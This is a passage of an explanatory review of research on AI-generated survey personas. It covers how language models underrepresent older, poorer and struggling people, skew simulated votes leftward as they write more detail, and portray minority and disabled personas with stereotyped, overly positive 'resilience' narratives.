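*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared generated profiles of people in 41 American occupations with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The profiles came from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and the prompt included no instruction about balance. Each profile had a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. The researchers collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, from which they collected 1,000 per occupation.

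The models mostly produced the same kind of person over and over. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same one. Van der Linden and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each group

For gender, H is 1 if there are equal numbers of men and women and 0 if everyone has the same gender. The average H was 0.66 for real occupations, but only 0.15 for Mistral, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Gemini.

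The models usually chose the gender that is more common in the real occupation, so almost all nurses were women and almost all truck drivers were men. But in 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs, the model got the majority wrong, and in 20 of those it made a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women make up 23% of American chefs but between 59% and 100% of the invented ones, depending on the model. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues connect this with Google's efforts to make its output more diverse.

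The evidence that the models lose variety is stronger than the evidence that they invent too many or too few women overall. The simple average across occupations shows slightly too many women. A regression that estimates the error for an occupation with a typical share of women finds that the share is 7 to 11 percentage points too high for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, 8 points too low for Gemini, and 6 points too low when all four models are pooled.

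The errors by race were larger. On average, the share of white workers among the personas was 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers was 9 points too low, while the Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share was 12 points too high. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, and the Asian share of Mistral's biologists was 87 points too high. The average error for Black workers was the smallest of the four, but they make up a small share of most occupations, so they were almost entirely missing from many occupations.

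Part of the white shortfall may arise because the official statistics also count Hispanic workers under a race, often white, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of personas more than one label. Suppose 80% of the workers in some occupation are white, and a quarter of those are also Hispanic. A model that copied this workforce exactly but labelled the Hispanic workers only as "Hispanic" would produce 60% white workers, 20 points below the official figure. This affects the Black shortfall much less, because far fewer Black workers are also Hispanic.

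All four models underrepresented Black workers by about 11 percentage points in a typical occupation. They also underrepresented white workers, by amounts ranging from 18 points for DeepSeek to 44 for Gemini. Yet only Gemini came close to the racial variety of the real workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 compared with 1.32. A sample can therefore be as racially varied as the real population even when its racial proportions are wrong.

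The two studies found opposite racial skews. GPT-4o's personas were 99% white when generated from a personality questionnaire, but GPT-4 generated too few white workers when given an occupation. The studies used different model versions, but their prompts also gave different cues, since "housekeeper" suggests a particular ethnicity, whereas "often feels lonely" does not. Adding non-white personas to every sample would therefore make the questionnaire sample more representative but the occupation sample less so.

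### Old age, unemployment and low income

The occupation audit covers only people with jobs. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) let OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B choose each persona's occupation, age, gender and country. They selected ten attitudes, such as religiosity, trust and happiness, and asked the model to write one persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations.

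Almost 99% of the personas were in their thirties or forties. Only 0.03%, or about 28 personas, were in their sixties, and almost none were older. Just 0.17% were outside the labour force. The design made exactly a quarter of the personas "not at all happy", but nearly all of these more than 23,000 personas were still of working age and had an occupation.

Greco and colleagues also asked the personas where they lived and how far they had gone in school. The most common profile was a university-educated city dweller, and it remained so when they repeated the study with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

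Newer models also favour younger people, at least in fiction. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B for stories on 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends. When the prompt gave no age, the main character was typically a young adult and rarely middle-aged or old. Stories differ from survey samples in that a writer might choose a young main character for dramatic reasons, though few of these subjects call for one.

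Developers sometimes leave older people out themselves. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for use on people's own devices, describes drawing the ages of personas for training data from a Beta(2,5) distribution that favours ages 25 to 35. Fewer than 1 in 200 draws from such a distribution fall in the top quarter of its range. The developers wanted personas that resembled AI users, so this choice may suit their purpose, but a survey that reused the personas would include very few pensioners.

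The wording of the prompt also affects which people a model invents. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, asked GPT-4 to invent people with a "profession" and got only 83 different jobs, including few of the manual jobs that many people do. Twenty of the personas were architects and 20 were entrepreneurs. In another sample, the researchers set the occupations to match the 2021 census of England and Wales. Its 310 personas had 272 different occupations, and some were retired or unemployed, but even the retired ones were no older than 60 because the prompt limited ages. Even with the occupations set, GPT-4 made about twice as many men as women.

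Evidence on income comes mainly from the salaries in the occupation audit. The models ranked occupations by pay fairly well but greatly overestimated salaries in prestigious jobs such as chief executive. In the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, American men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women. Among the personas from three of the four models, the typical gap was zero. A survey about money that used such personas would miss the women who earn less than men in the same job, as well as everyone who lives on a pension or benefits.

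Disability and housing are harder to assess because these studies did not prompt models for either. Research on disability has looked at how models portray disabled people rather than how often models invent them. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, found that social media posts that models wrote as disabled people were unrealistically positive. Even when a simulation includes older people, their troubles may not appear. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) reports that simulated elderly shoppers rarely mentioned their health, though this was an informal observation, not a count.

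### Why correct totals do not guarantee correct combinations

One way around these problems is to take the share of each age, sex and occupation from official statistics. These shares are marginal distributions, which describe one attribute at a time. The joint distribution gives the share of people with each combination of attributes. As in the earlier example of the town of renters and owners, personas can match every marginal distribution without matching the joint distribution.

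Take another invented town, of 1,000 adults, in which 100 are disabled, 200 are poor and 40 are both. A program that draws the two attributes independently multiplies their shares:

P(disabled and poor) = P(disabled) × P(poor) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Drawing disability and poverty independently produces about 20 people who are both disabled and poor, half the real number, although both totals are correct. Those totals are consistent with any number from 0 to 100. Hardships often occur together, so drawing them independently spreads them across too many people and leaves out many of those who are worst off.

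NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million adult personas released in April 2026, has errors of this kind. A statistical program chose the personas' attributes, and Google's Gemma 4 31B then wrote their biographies. NVIDIA acknowledges in its description of the dataset that sex, income, education and field of study affect a persona's occupation independently of one another.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the personas with Korean official statistics. The totals for age, sex and province were close, although the dataset had 7 percentage points too many people with bachelor's degrees. Several combinations were far off:

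| Group | Official figures | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 10% | 29% |
| Women among managers | 19% | 40% |
| Education graduates who work in professional jobs | 83% | 40% |
| Men in their early twenties on active military service | 26–29% | 1% |
| Men aged 60 and over in the labour force | 58% | 44% |
| Women aged 60 and over in the labour force | 41% | 28% |

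South Korea conscripts young men, yet the personas were more likely to be on active service in their early thirties than in their early twenties. A survey about conscription simulated with these personas would include the right number of young men but almost no conscripts. It would also underestimate how many older Koreans still work.

Some of these comparisons are rough. Bae estimated the military figure from yearbook and population data for ages 19 to 22, but the personas in that row are aged 19 to 25. He also counted job-seekers as outside the labour force, unlike official statistics, so part of the gap among older people comes from this difference in definition. The graduate figures come from a 2018 survey of recent graduates, but limiting the comparison to personas aged 23 to 26 widened the gap for education graduates.

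Some combinations were accurate. First names matched years of birth, with old-fashioned names among the old, and marital status was within 3 points of the official figures for each sex. NVIDIA's American personas had problems similar to the Korean ones. About half of the construction labourers were women, compared with about 4% in reality. Bae could not determine whether NVIDIA's design, the default settings of its software or the language model caused these errors.

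### What reweighting repairs

Even the match on age, sex and province depends on which official figures the researcher uses. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, divided the same Korean personas into 204 groups by sex, age band and province. The total variation distance from the April 2026 resident register was 0.0181, so the share of any group formed from these attributes differs from the register by at most 1.81 percentage points, about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people.

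The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.0056. This is almost as low as possible, since a random sample of a million people from that population would typically be 0.0051 away by chance. Adding foreign residents to the census population raised the distance to 0.0142.

South Korea is also ageing quickly. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of the personas, which matched the register in January 2025 but was 1.1 points too low by April 2026. In those 15 months, the makeup of the real population changed more than twice as much as the personas had differed from the January register. A persona dataset can therefore have too few old people simply because it is out of date.

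Reweighting can correct this without changing any personas. Song and Hong tested two methods that pollsters already use:

- **Cell poststratification** gives each persona in a group a weight equal to the group's official share divided by its share of the personas. If a group is 3% of the population but 2.5% of the personas, each member counts as 1.2 people.
- **Raking** needs only the totals for each attribute. It adjusts the weights until the sexes match, then the age bands, then the provinces, and repeats the cycle until all three match at once.

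Cell poststratification reduced the distance from the April 2026 register to zero, which it always does when every group has at least one persona. Raking reduced the distance only from 0.0181 to 0.0073, because it corrects totals but not all combinations. The corrections were mild, with cell poststratification weights between 0.87 and 1.24. With single years of age instead of age bands, however, 25 of the 2,754 groups had no personas, so weighting could not correct them.

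Reweighting by age, sex and province does not correct the personas' education, occupation, biography text or way of answering. A researcher could also weight by military service, but raising conscripts from 1% to 25% of young men would mean counting each one 25 times. The personas of Greco and colleagues would need far larger weights. If a third of the sample should be 60 or older, each of the roughly 28 personas in their sixties would have to count about 1,100 times, and those 28 would represent the views of all older people.

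## What happens as the model writes more of the persona

Reweighting doesn't change the text of each persona, and a model writes much of that text. In the main experiment on how this text affects survey results, Li and colleagues drew people from census data, let models write more and more of each persona, and compared the answers. They first released the study in March 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, as a position paper calling for a rigorous science of persona generation.

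### One woman at four levels of detail

The experiment uses four kinds of persona. Li and colleagues illustrate them with a woman in Texas:

| Kind of persona | What the model writes | The woman in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing | Female, 32, Hispanic, lives in Texas |
| Objective table | Facts that someone could check | Has Mexican ancestry, speaks Spanish at home, studied business administration, works full-time as a financial analyst for a private company |
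| Subjective table | Character, habits and beliefs as well | Corrects people's grammar, speaks confidently, reads and volunteers, lives a fairly quiet and comfortable life, is a moderate and an independent |
| Descriptive | A free biography | Is now called Elena Moreno, grew up with a strong connection to her Mexican-American heritage and excelled in her education |

The model fills in the objective table by choosing from the Census Bureau's categories, and the subjective table by completing a template in its own words. It writes the descriptive persona directly from the four census facts, without a template. According to Li and colleagues, this last method is the most common way to produce personas in bulk in industry.

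Li and colleagues drew 1,000 people for each of the 50 states and had six open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Athene 70B, Nemotron 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5 72B) write the other three versions. This produced 900,000 personas, most of the roughly one million they published. They then gave a model a persona and a multiple-choice question, and told it to stay unbiased and choose the answer that suited the persona. Trying several wordings that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

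### Votes, opinions and tastes

When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as them, the meta personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona. With descriptive personas, Kamala Harris won every state in the simulation, although Donald Trump won 31 of the 50 in reality. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also drifted left, even though Llama's training data presumably included the results of those elections.

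Li and colleagues then had each of the six models answer as the personas that each model had written, 36 pairings in all. They used Santurkar and colleagues' matching score, which in a two-candidate race is 1 minus the error in each candidate's vote share, so a score of 0.85 means an error of 15 percentage points. The pattern persisted across the pairings, which shows that it does not depend on models answering as personas they wrote themselves.

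Li and colleagues call the bias "universal", which is too strong. Athene and Nemotron are Llama models that other companies trained further, so four of the six models are based on Llama.

The experiment also used the first 500 questions of OpinionQA, which cover 15 topics from guns to driverless cars. The kind of persona affected how well the answers matched real Americans' answers, more on some topics than on others. Li and colleagues rank the topics by how much the score varied between the four kinds of persona. This ranking shows that the persona's text matters, but not that biographies did worst on every topic.

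The personas also answered 20 questions about their tastes, written for the study. One was a choice between a $35,000 car with low emissions and a $25,000 car with higher emissions. As the personas gained subjective detail, they more often chose the expensive, cleaner car. They also came to rate degrees in the liberal arts and humanities above degrees in science and engineering, and to prefer the musical *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Nobody put these questions to real people, so the size of the error is unknown. But all four kinds of persona represent the same population, so when their answers differ, at most one kind can be accurate.

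### The language of the biographies

To find out why the answers moved, Li and colleagues analysed the personas' text with TextBlob, a sentiment tool that works from a word list. The tone became more positive as the model wrote more, and descriptive personas were clearly the most positive. The longer personas also scored as more subjective, meaning they contained more opinion and feeling.

In the descriptive personas for Florida, the most frequent words included "love", "proud", "family", "community", "education" and "heritage". Words for hardship, social difficulties or bad experiences were notably absent. Li and colleagues suggest that models may systematically avoid less favourable descriptions of people. (How training could produce such a habit is the subject of a later section.)

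This evidence is weaker than the evidence on votes. A table entry such as "Financial Analyst" contains no emotional words, while almost any biography does, so part of the rise in positive tone comes from switching from tables to prose. Li and colleagues also had no biographies by real people for comparison. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did, and they also found the model-written ones more positive, which makes the conclusion more credible.

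The absence of words about hardship is harder to interpret, because the analysis used a word cloud, which shows only the most common words in a text. Even if one biography in five mentioned a hardship, one person might have lost a job, another a husband and a third a home, so no single word would be frequent enough to appear. The biographies may well leave hardship out, but showing that would require a count of themes.

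### Does the cheerful tone cause the skewed answers?

Li and colleagues argue that positive and emotional descriptions naturally lead to skewed answers, especially on social issues. Their experiment cannot establish this, because a biography is longer and more cheerful than a list of four census facts, and it also gives the person schooling, a career, values and a place in a community. No version of the experiment added or removed hardship while keeping everything else the same.

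The formula for silicon sampling shows how added details can shift a result. As before, B is a person's census background and V is a vote. Let D be the details that the writing model adds. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B, D) × Q(D | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B and details D

Here Q(D | B) is how often the writing model gives those details to people with that background. If Q matched reality and the answering model were perfect, the total would be exactly the same as with the census facts alone. Invented details can make individual personas more varied, but they contain no new information about the population. They could still help an imperfect answering model if it simulates people more accurately from a full description than from four facts. But any error in Q adds another source of error to the result.

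Suppose that 40% of a group have a degree, and that 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else vote Democratic. The group's Democratic share is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%. If the writing model gives 90% of the group a degree, without making any persona more cheerful, the share rises to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, which is a majority.

Part of the drift probably comes from the education and jobs that models give personas. When a model fills in these details, it tends to produce graduates and professionals, and American graduates lean Democratic. A cheerful tone can't explain any drift that begins in the objective tables, because they cover schooling and jobs but not feelings.

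It is also unclear why removing hardship would move votes to the left. The simulated votes drifted left in 2016 and 2024, when the Democrats were in power, and also in 2020, when the Republicans were. People without troubles may have less reason to be angry with the government, but that should favour the party in power, so it doesn't explain the drift in 2020.

**Political cues.** A more likely explanation is that the added text indicates to the answering model how the person votes. Subjective tables do this directly by listing an ideology and a party. Biographies can do it indirectly, because a model may associate volunteering and pride in one's heritage with liberals.

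Models rely heavily on such cues. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes 14,000 personas, each with the attributes of one respondent in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as these personas. The attributes explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the real people's answers. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When the researchers removed the most influential attribute, the second most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Deleting the political party from a biography may therefore have little effect if the model can use the person's values instead.

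Newer models also put too much weight on party. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol on American surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real people, and GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme. If a writing model invents slightly too many liberals, an answering model of this kind will give the extra liberals almost uniformly liberal answers. *Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations* also supports this. Its researchers removed layers of polarizing identity from their personas one at a time and found that minor changes significantly altered the simulation's outcome.

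Some models favour the left when they answer, whatever persona they are given. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025), models including Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 mostly chose left-wing winners, and telling a model to vote as a particular person made little difference. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), 97% of politically moderate simulated voters chose progressive candidates until the researchers rewrote the prompt to counteract this.

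A constant lean can't explain the drift by itself, because it would affect the meta personas just as much. But it could combine with the added text. Elena is a moderate and an independent, which is ordinary for a Texan. If the answering model picks the Democrat for nearly all moderates, a writing model can produce a Democratic landslide just by inventing many moderates, even though the personas would look politically balanced to anyone who read them.

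Li and colleagues' published personas would allow a partial test of these explanations. A researcher could count the party affiliations and degrees in the tables, weight the personas to match the real electorate, and measure the remaining drift, which is the only part that could be due to tone.

### Later tests of added detail

No one seems to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2026, but several studies test the broader claim that richer personas are less representative. Their results conflict, partly because "richer" means different things in different studies.

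The strongest support comes from Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. At each level, they recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it answered questions as each persona, and measured how far apart the personas were. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell 59%, from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed, even though extra attributes should have made them easier to tell apart.

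The drop was 35% in the base version of the same model. In Llama 3.2 90B, it was 29% before instruction tuning and 55% after. Post-training therefore seems to worsen the effect without being its only cause. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because expanding the same attributes into texts of more than 2,000 tokens did not make the personas steadily more alike.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had personas predict whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement, since distances inside a model are not survey answers. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed, model-written customer profiles and 50.7% for expert-defined profiles. For marketing emails, the simple personas scored 70% and the model-written profiles 58.6%. These results show that a profile can look more informative to a marketer while making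 predictions worse. The tests concern an audience's reactions, so they don't show whether a sample resembles a population.

Even true details don't always make a model's answers more accurate. Taday Morocho and colleagues gave two open chat models several attributes of real Americans from the World Values Survey and compared more than 70,000 answers. The personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall, and they often made the models' answers match the respondents' less closely. Answers to most questions barely changed, but there were large distortions for a few questions and some underrepresented groups. Because these attributes came from real people rather than a model, part of the problem must lie in how models use a persona, regardless of who wrote it.

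When Bang and colleagues added backstories to personas whose party and ideology came from real survey records, the main effect was instead to make the answers more random. When asked the same questions twice, Qwen personas with backstories or similar additions were only 33 to 59% as consistent as real people asked ten days apart. The researchers had adjusted all the answers to match each party's real averages. This would have removed any drift to the left, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the election maps.

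Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reached the opposite conclusion. They also started from census data and had a model add life experiences, interests and habits. As the profiles became more detailed and realistic, the personas' scores on a personality test became more stable and easier to tell apart. Changes in personality with age also came closer to the pattern in human surveys.

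The two results are compatible. Bai and colleagues measured personality, and a biography that describes someone as organised and shy gives a model direct evidence for a personality test but not for how that person votes, which the model has to infer from stereotypes. Personas can also be stable and distinct from one another while consistently misrepresenting the population. A sample could therefore become more accurate on personality and less accurate on politics.

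The objections to model-written biographies do not apply to detail taken from real people. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) attributes the benefit of personas to evidence about real behaviour and not simply to richer text. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), personas that included real survey answers were more varied than personas with demographics alone.

### Adding hardship to an otherwise fixed persona

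*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the missing experiment, but it measures personality instead of votes. It used 100 personas with fixed genders, regions and personalities. Each persona took a personality test and was then given one of 11 life events, such as unemployment, divorce or chronic illness. It wrote a short reflection on the event and took the test again. The 11 main models included GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

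The personas changed after hardship, often in an improbably constructive way. Research suggests that people become less conscientious (less organised and hard-working) after losing a job. In the typical model, 45% of personas became more conscientious after losing theirs, and only 10% became less so. Chronic illness made 49% of personas more prone to worry, as expected, but 33% became more conscientious and only 17% less so, again the reverse of the human pattern. For almost every combination of model, event and trait, the personas' changes also varied less than people's do.

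If these results carry over to surveys, adding "lost her job last year" to a biography would not be enough to restore what is missing, because the model may answer as if losing the job had improved her. The reflection may have encouraged this, since people who write about a setback often look for a lesson in it. The effect on opinions is also uncertain. In a follow-up with eight models, changes on the personality test were almost unrelated to changes in the personas' practical decisions, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105.

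*PTCBENCH* (2026), by contrast, found that negative events caused large shifts in personality, often many times the size of those in people. In AutoGen, a system for building AI agents, conscientiousness fell sharply after unemployment. So even the direction of the effect depends on the system and the test.

A cleaner experiment would take one biography and change a single sentence, so that Elena either lost her job last year or moved to a different office. Her party and all other details would stay the same, and several models would answer as both versions of her.

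Even this might not isolate hardship. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed one attribute of a persona and found that unrelated choices often changed too. For example, a persona who liked taking risks also chose a different colour of phone case. Even when the persona was said to have no preference on the unrelated matter, its choices still shifted in 38 to 76% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced this to at most 3.6%.

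The same could happen if Elena lost her job. The model might treat her as less educated or more conservative, which would change her vote for reasons unrelated to unemployment. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that to prevent this, the biography would have to give her a definite party and views on related issues, since calling her an independent would still let the model vary her politics.

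## How personas of disadvantaged groups are written

The biographies that Li and colleagues analysed seldom mentioned hardship. When a prompt says that a persona is Black or disabled, the description often includes hardship, but usually as a difficulty that has already made the person stronger. A sample of such personas can therefore include many accounts of hardship but almost nobody who is struggling now.

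### Race, heritage and resilience

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recruited their 126 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They included between 21 and 28 people from each of five groups: Black, Native American, Asian, Hispanic and white. Each person answered six questions about themselves, their average day, their aspirations, their defining traits, their values and their skills. This produced 756 texts.

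GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing matching personas. A prompt might begin "You are a 32-year-old Black woman". The researchers used four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. Across the three models, this produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 texts.

People of every race wrote mainly about work, family and daily life, while the models kept returning to race. The log-odds test described earlier picked out words that were distinctive of each group, including these:

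| Group | Models' texts | People's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, justice, uplift, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| Native American | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, design |
| White | Midwest, hiking, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, children |

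Some of the human participants' words also fit stereotypes, such as "math" and "anime". But only 26 participants were Asian, so a few enthusiasts could have put those words on the list.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the way models write these personas "algorithmic othering". Othering means treating people as "not one of us". The personas' minority identity is obvious, but they are less convincing as individuals.

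Personas from the same minority group also resembled each other. When the prompt gave only a race, the models' texts scored 1.68 for variety of meaning among white personas, but 1.39 among Black, 1.19 among Hispanic, 1.11 among Asian and 1.10 among Native American ones. The human texts scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in all five groups. (The published formula cannot give an average much above 1, so the scores must be on some other scale, and only comparisons between them are informative.)

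The models' texts were more positive in tone than the human texts for every racial group, and the gap was widest for minorities. Hispanic personas, for example, scored 0.81, against 0.48 for the human texts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", meaning praise that hides a stereotype. A story that credits a Black persona's success to her resilience sounds admiring, but it still defines her by adversity. White personas were instead described by interests such as hiking.

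The comparison is slightly uneven because every prompt told the model the persona's race, whereas the participants simply described themselves. "White" was a distinctive word in the white personas' texts, so the models were partly repeating their prompts. But repetition cannot explain the words "resilience" or "uplift", and race remained the main theme even when the prompt gave a full profile.

Race seems to matter much less once a persona answers a survey. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) found that simulated respondents' answers systematically failed to reflect race and religion, the strongest influences on real people's opinions.

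### Disability as adversity overcome

The story of overcoming hardship is clearest in posts that models write as disabled people. Bombieri and colleagues collected 1,080 such posts from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, and compared them with 1,250 posts by disabled people on Reddit forums about the same conditions. The prompts asked for a social media post by someone with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or an unnamed disability.

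Between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts were positive, while 53% of the real posts were negative. A program trained to detect signs of depression found them in 47% of the real posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's 360 posts, 60 of which were supposed to come from a person with depression.

The real posts more often contained words such as "job", "pain", "money", "doctor", "debt" and "homeless", while the models' posts more often contained "community", "journey", "inclusion" and "grateful". The models' posts also tended to move from a challenge to personal growth and then to acceptance. Writing as an autistic person, Gemini produced "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents", whereas a real autistic user wrote, "I'm so close to a meltdown at all times."

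The models also wrote 1,080 posts as simply "a person". These were almost all positive too, but they had no story of growth. They typically described one pleasant day, with a hike, a home-made pasta dinner or a freelance project. In all three models, the posts by disabled personas contained more words linked to sadness and fewer linked to joy than these posts did. Among the emotional words that distinguished the two groups, 39% of the associations were negative for disabled personas and 21% for the "a person" posts.

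The models both idealised disabled people and associated them with more negative emotion. These findings are compatible because a story of triumph needs a hardship to overcome. "Struggle" and "isolated" entered the posts along with "proud" and "victory", while careers, festivals and sunsets became rarer. The disabled personas therefore had fewer of life's ordinary pleasures and fewer unresolved problems.

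The evidence for extra negative emotion is weaker than the evidence for idealisation. The researchers counted emotional words from a fixed list that includes "disability", "blindness" and "depression", so part of the difference may come from naming the condition.

The Reddit posts are also an imperfect standard. People often visit a forum about their condition when they need advice or want to complain, and 204 of the posts came from a forum about depression. The models had to introduce themselves, which encourages a more cheerful tone. These differences probably exaggerate the gap between the posts and the personas, but they do not explain why a persona with depression shows no sign of it.

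### Hardship in questionnaires

Models assume more disadvantage when they fill in a questionnaire, where they cannot tell a story of triumph. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) had models take on the personas of 200 US residents and answer questions about their backgrounds. Personas with a disability reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life.

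*Who's Asking?* (2025) describes a similar shift in eight instruction-tuned models that guessed facts about a user. They mostly guessed that users were well off, but guessed low income more often when the user had a disability, especially one affecting movement or speech.

Some of this shift is realistic, because disabled people have lower incomes on average. The shift amounts to a stereotype only if the simulated difference is larger than the real one.

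Unpleasant traits can return in the same way. Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, gave two psychological questionnaires to AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for company. The prompts stated each companion's race but no stereotypical traits. Asian male companions scored as more submissive than white male companions with all three models tested (GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3.5 9B and Ministral 14B). Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male companions scored as more aggressive than white male companions with the two open models, Qwen and Ministral.

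These results suggest that a persona of someone from a disadvantaged group can be realistic in some parts and too favorable in others. For example, its table of attributes can list a realistically low income while its biography describes a life without money worries. A researcher who compared only the table with official figures would miss the problem in the biography.

### Accurate facts in a cheerful voice

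Giving a model better information about a group does not necessarily correct the tone of its personas. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines Persona-L, a tool that lets designers chat with simulated people who have Down syndrome. Before each reply, the tool gives the language model relevant passages from a collection of real-world material. Ten caregivers and specialists each created three personas and talked to one of them.

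Participants found many of the facts in the personas accurate. The personas used visual schedules and checklists, and one liked Taylor Swift, a detail that a participant recognised from students with Down syndrome. But the personas were relentlessly happy. "Everything has an exclamation point," said one participant, and another noticed that the persona never talked about struggles.

The personas also spoke in long, polished sentences. Some people with Down syndrome speak only in single words or short phrases, so the personas left out a difficulty that affects much of their daily life. A designer who tested an app on one might wrongly conclude that the app's instructions were simple enough.

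Part of the cheerfulness probably came from the tool, which deliberately emphasises people's abilities. The stereotype that people with Down syndrome are always happy is also much older than language models. The study therefore shows that accurate sources are not enough to remove a stereotype, but it does not show how much of the stereotype comes from the model.

Wu and colleagues added a program that checks each sentence for stereotypes. It scored 99% on test sentences about Down syndrome, but the test was easy because GPT-4 had generated most of the examples from 30 originals. The program also judges one sentence at a time, so it cannot detect when every sentence in a description is happy.

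Conflict was missing from the models' answers in a study of Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025). Seven models, including GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, answered questions about politics, religion and gender as men, women, members of four religions and supporters of the two main parties. Real people with the same identities answered the same questions.

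On a word-based happiness scale from 1 to 9, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the human answers 5.60. The models wrote "harmony" and "freedom" more often than people did, and "violence", "corruption" and "attacks" less often. In answers about a country's politics, these negative words usually refer to events, so their lower frequency suggests that the models left events out rather than merely describing them politely.

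One question was about who declared Bangladesh's independence in 1971. A real supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party accused the rival Awami League of deliberately distorting history. GPT-5, playing a supporter of the same party, wrote that the war of independence was "a collective effort of millions of Bengalis".

Three Bangladeshi annotators judged whether each answer was full or partial. They accepted about 87% of the human answers, 62% of GPT-5's and 37% of those from Jamba 1.5 Large, the weakest model. Personas of religious minorities scored especially low. The annotators accepted only 27% of Jamba's answers as a Buddhist, but at least 75% of the answers from every human group.

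Judging by the totals, only one person answered each question for each identity, so a few unusually outspoken participants could account for some of the difference in tone.

### Personas that seem too positive

Readers can notice that generated personas lack flaws. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people ten personas written by GPT-4o and ten written by human-computer interaction researchers and practitioners. The readers rated how likely each persona was to have been written by a human or an AI, and explained their ratings.

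The human authors wrote personas aged 10 to 72, including retirees, a firefighter and an unemployed person. GPT-4o's personas were aged 27 to 50, and all had office jobs in technology, business or management. One of them, a digital marketer called Jane Doe, spends her free time reading about marketing trends. A human author invented Henriette, a retired secretary of 72 who is afraid of online scams and has left a smartphone from her daughter in a drawer for three years.

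Readers could tell GPT-4o's personas from human-written ones better than chance, though far from perfectly. They rated GPT-4o's personas as more positive and more stereotypical, and several said they suspected an AI because a persona lacked faults. One wrote, "This profile just seems too perfect." Another thought a human had written a less flattering persona because "ai would not be so harsh".

The main difference readers described was writing style, such as the word "honed", though they also used excessive positivity as a clue. The prompt asked for "user personas", a genre from product design that may itself favour keen professionals. There were ten personas of each kind, so the results depend heavily on the particular examples.

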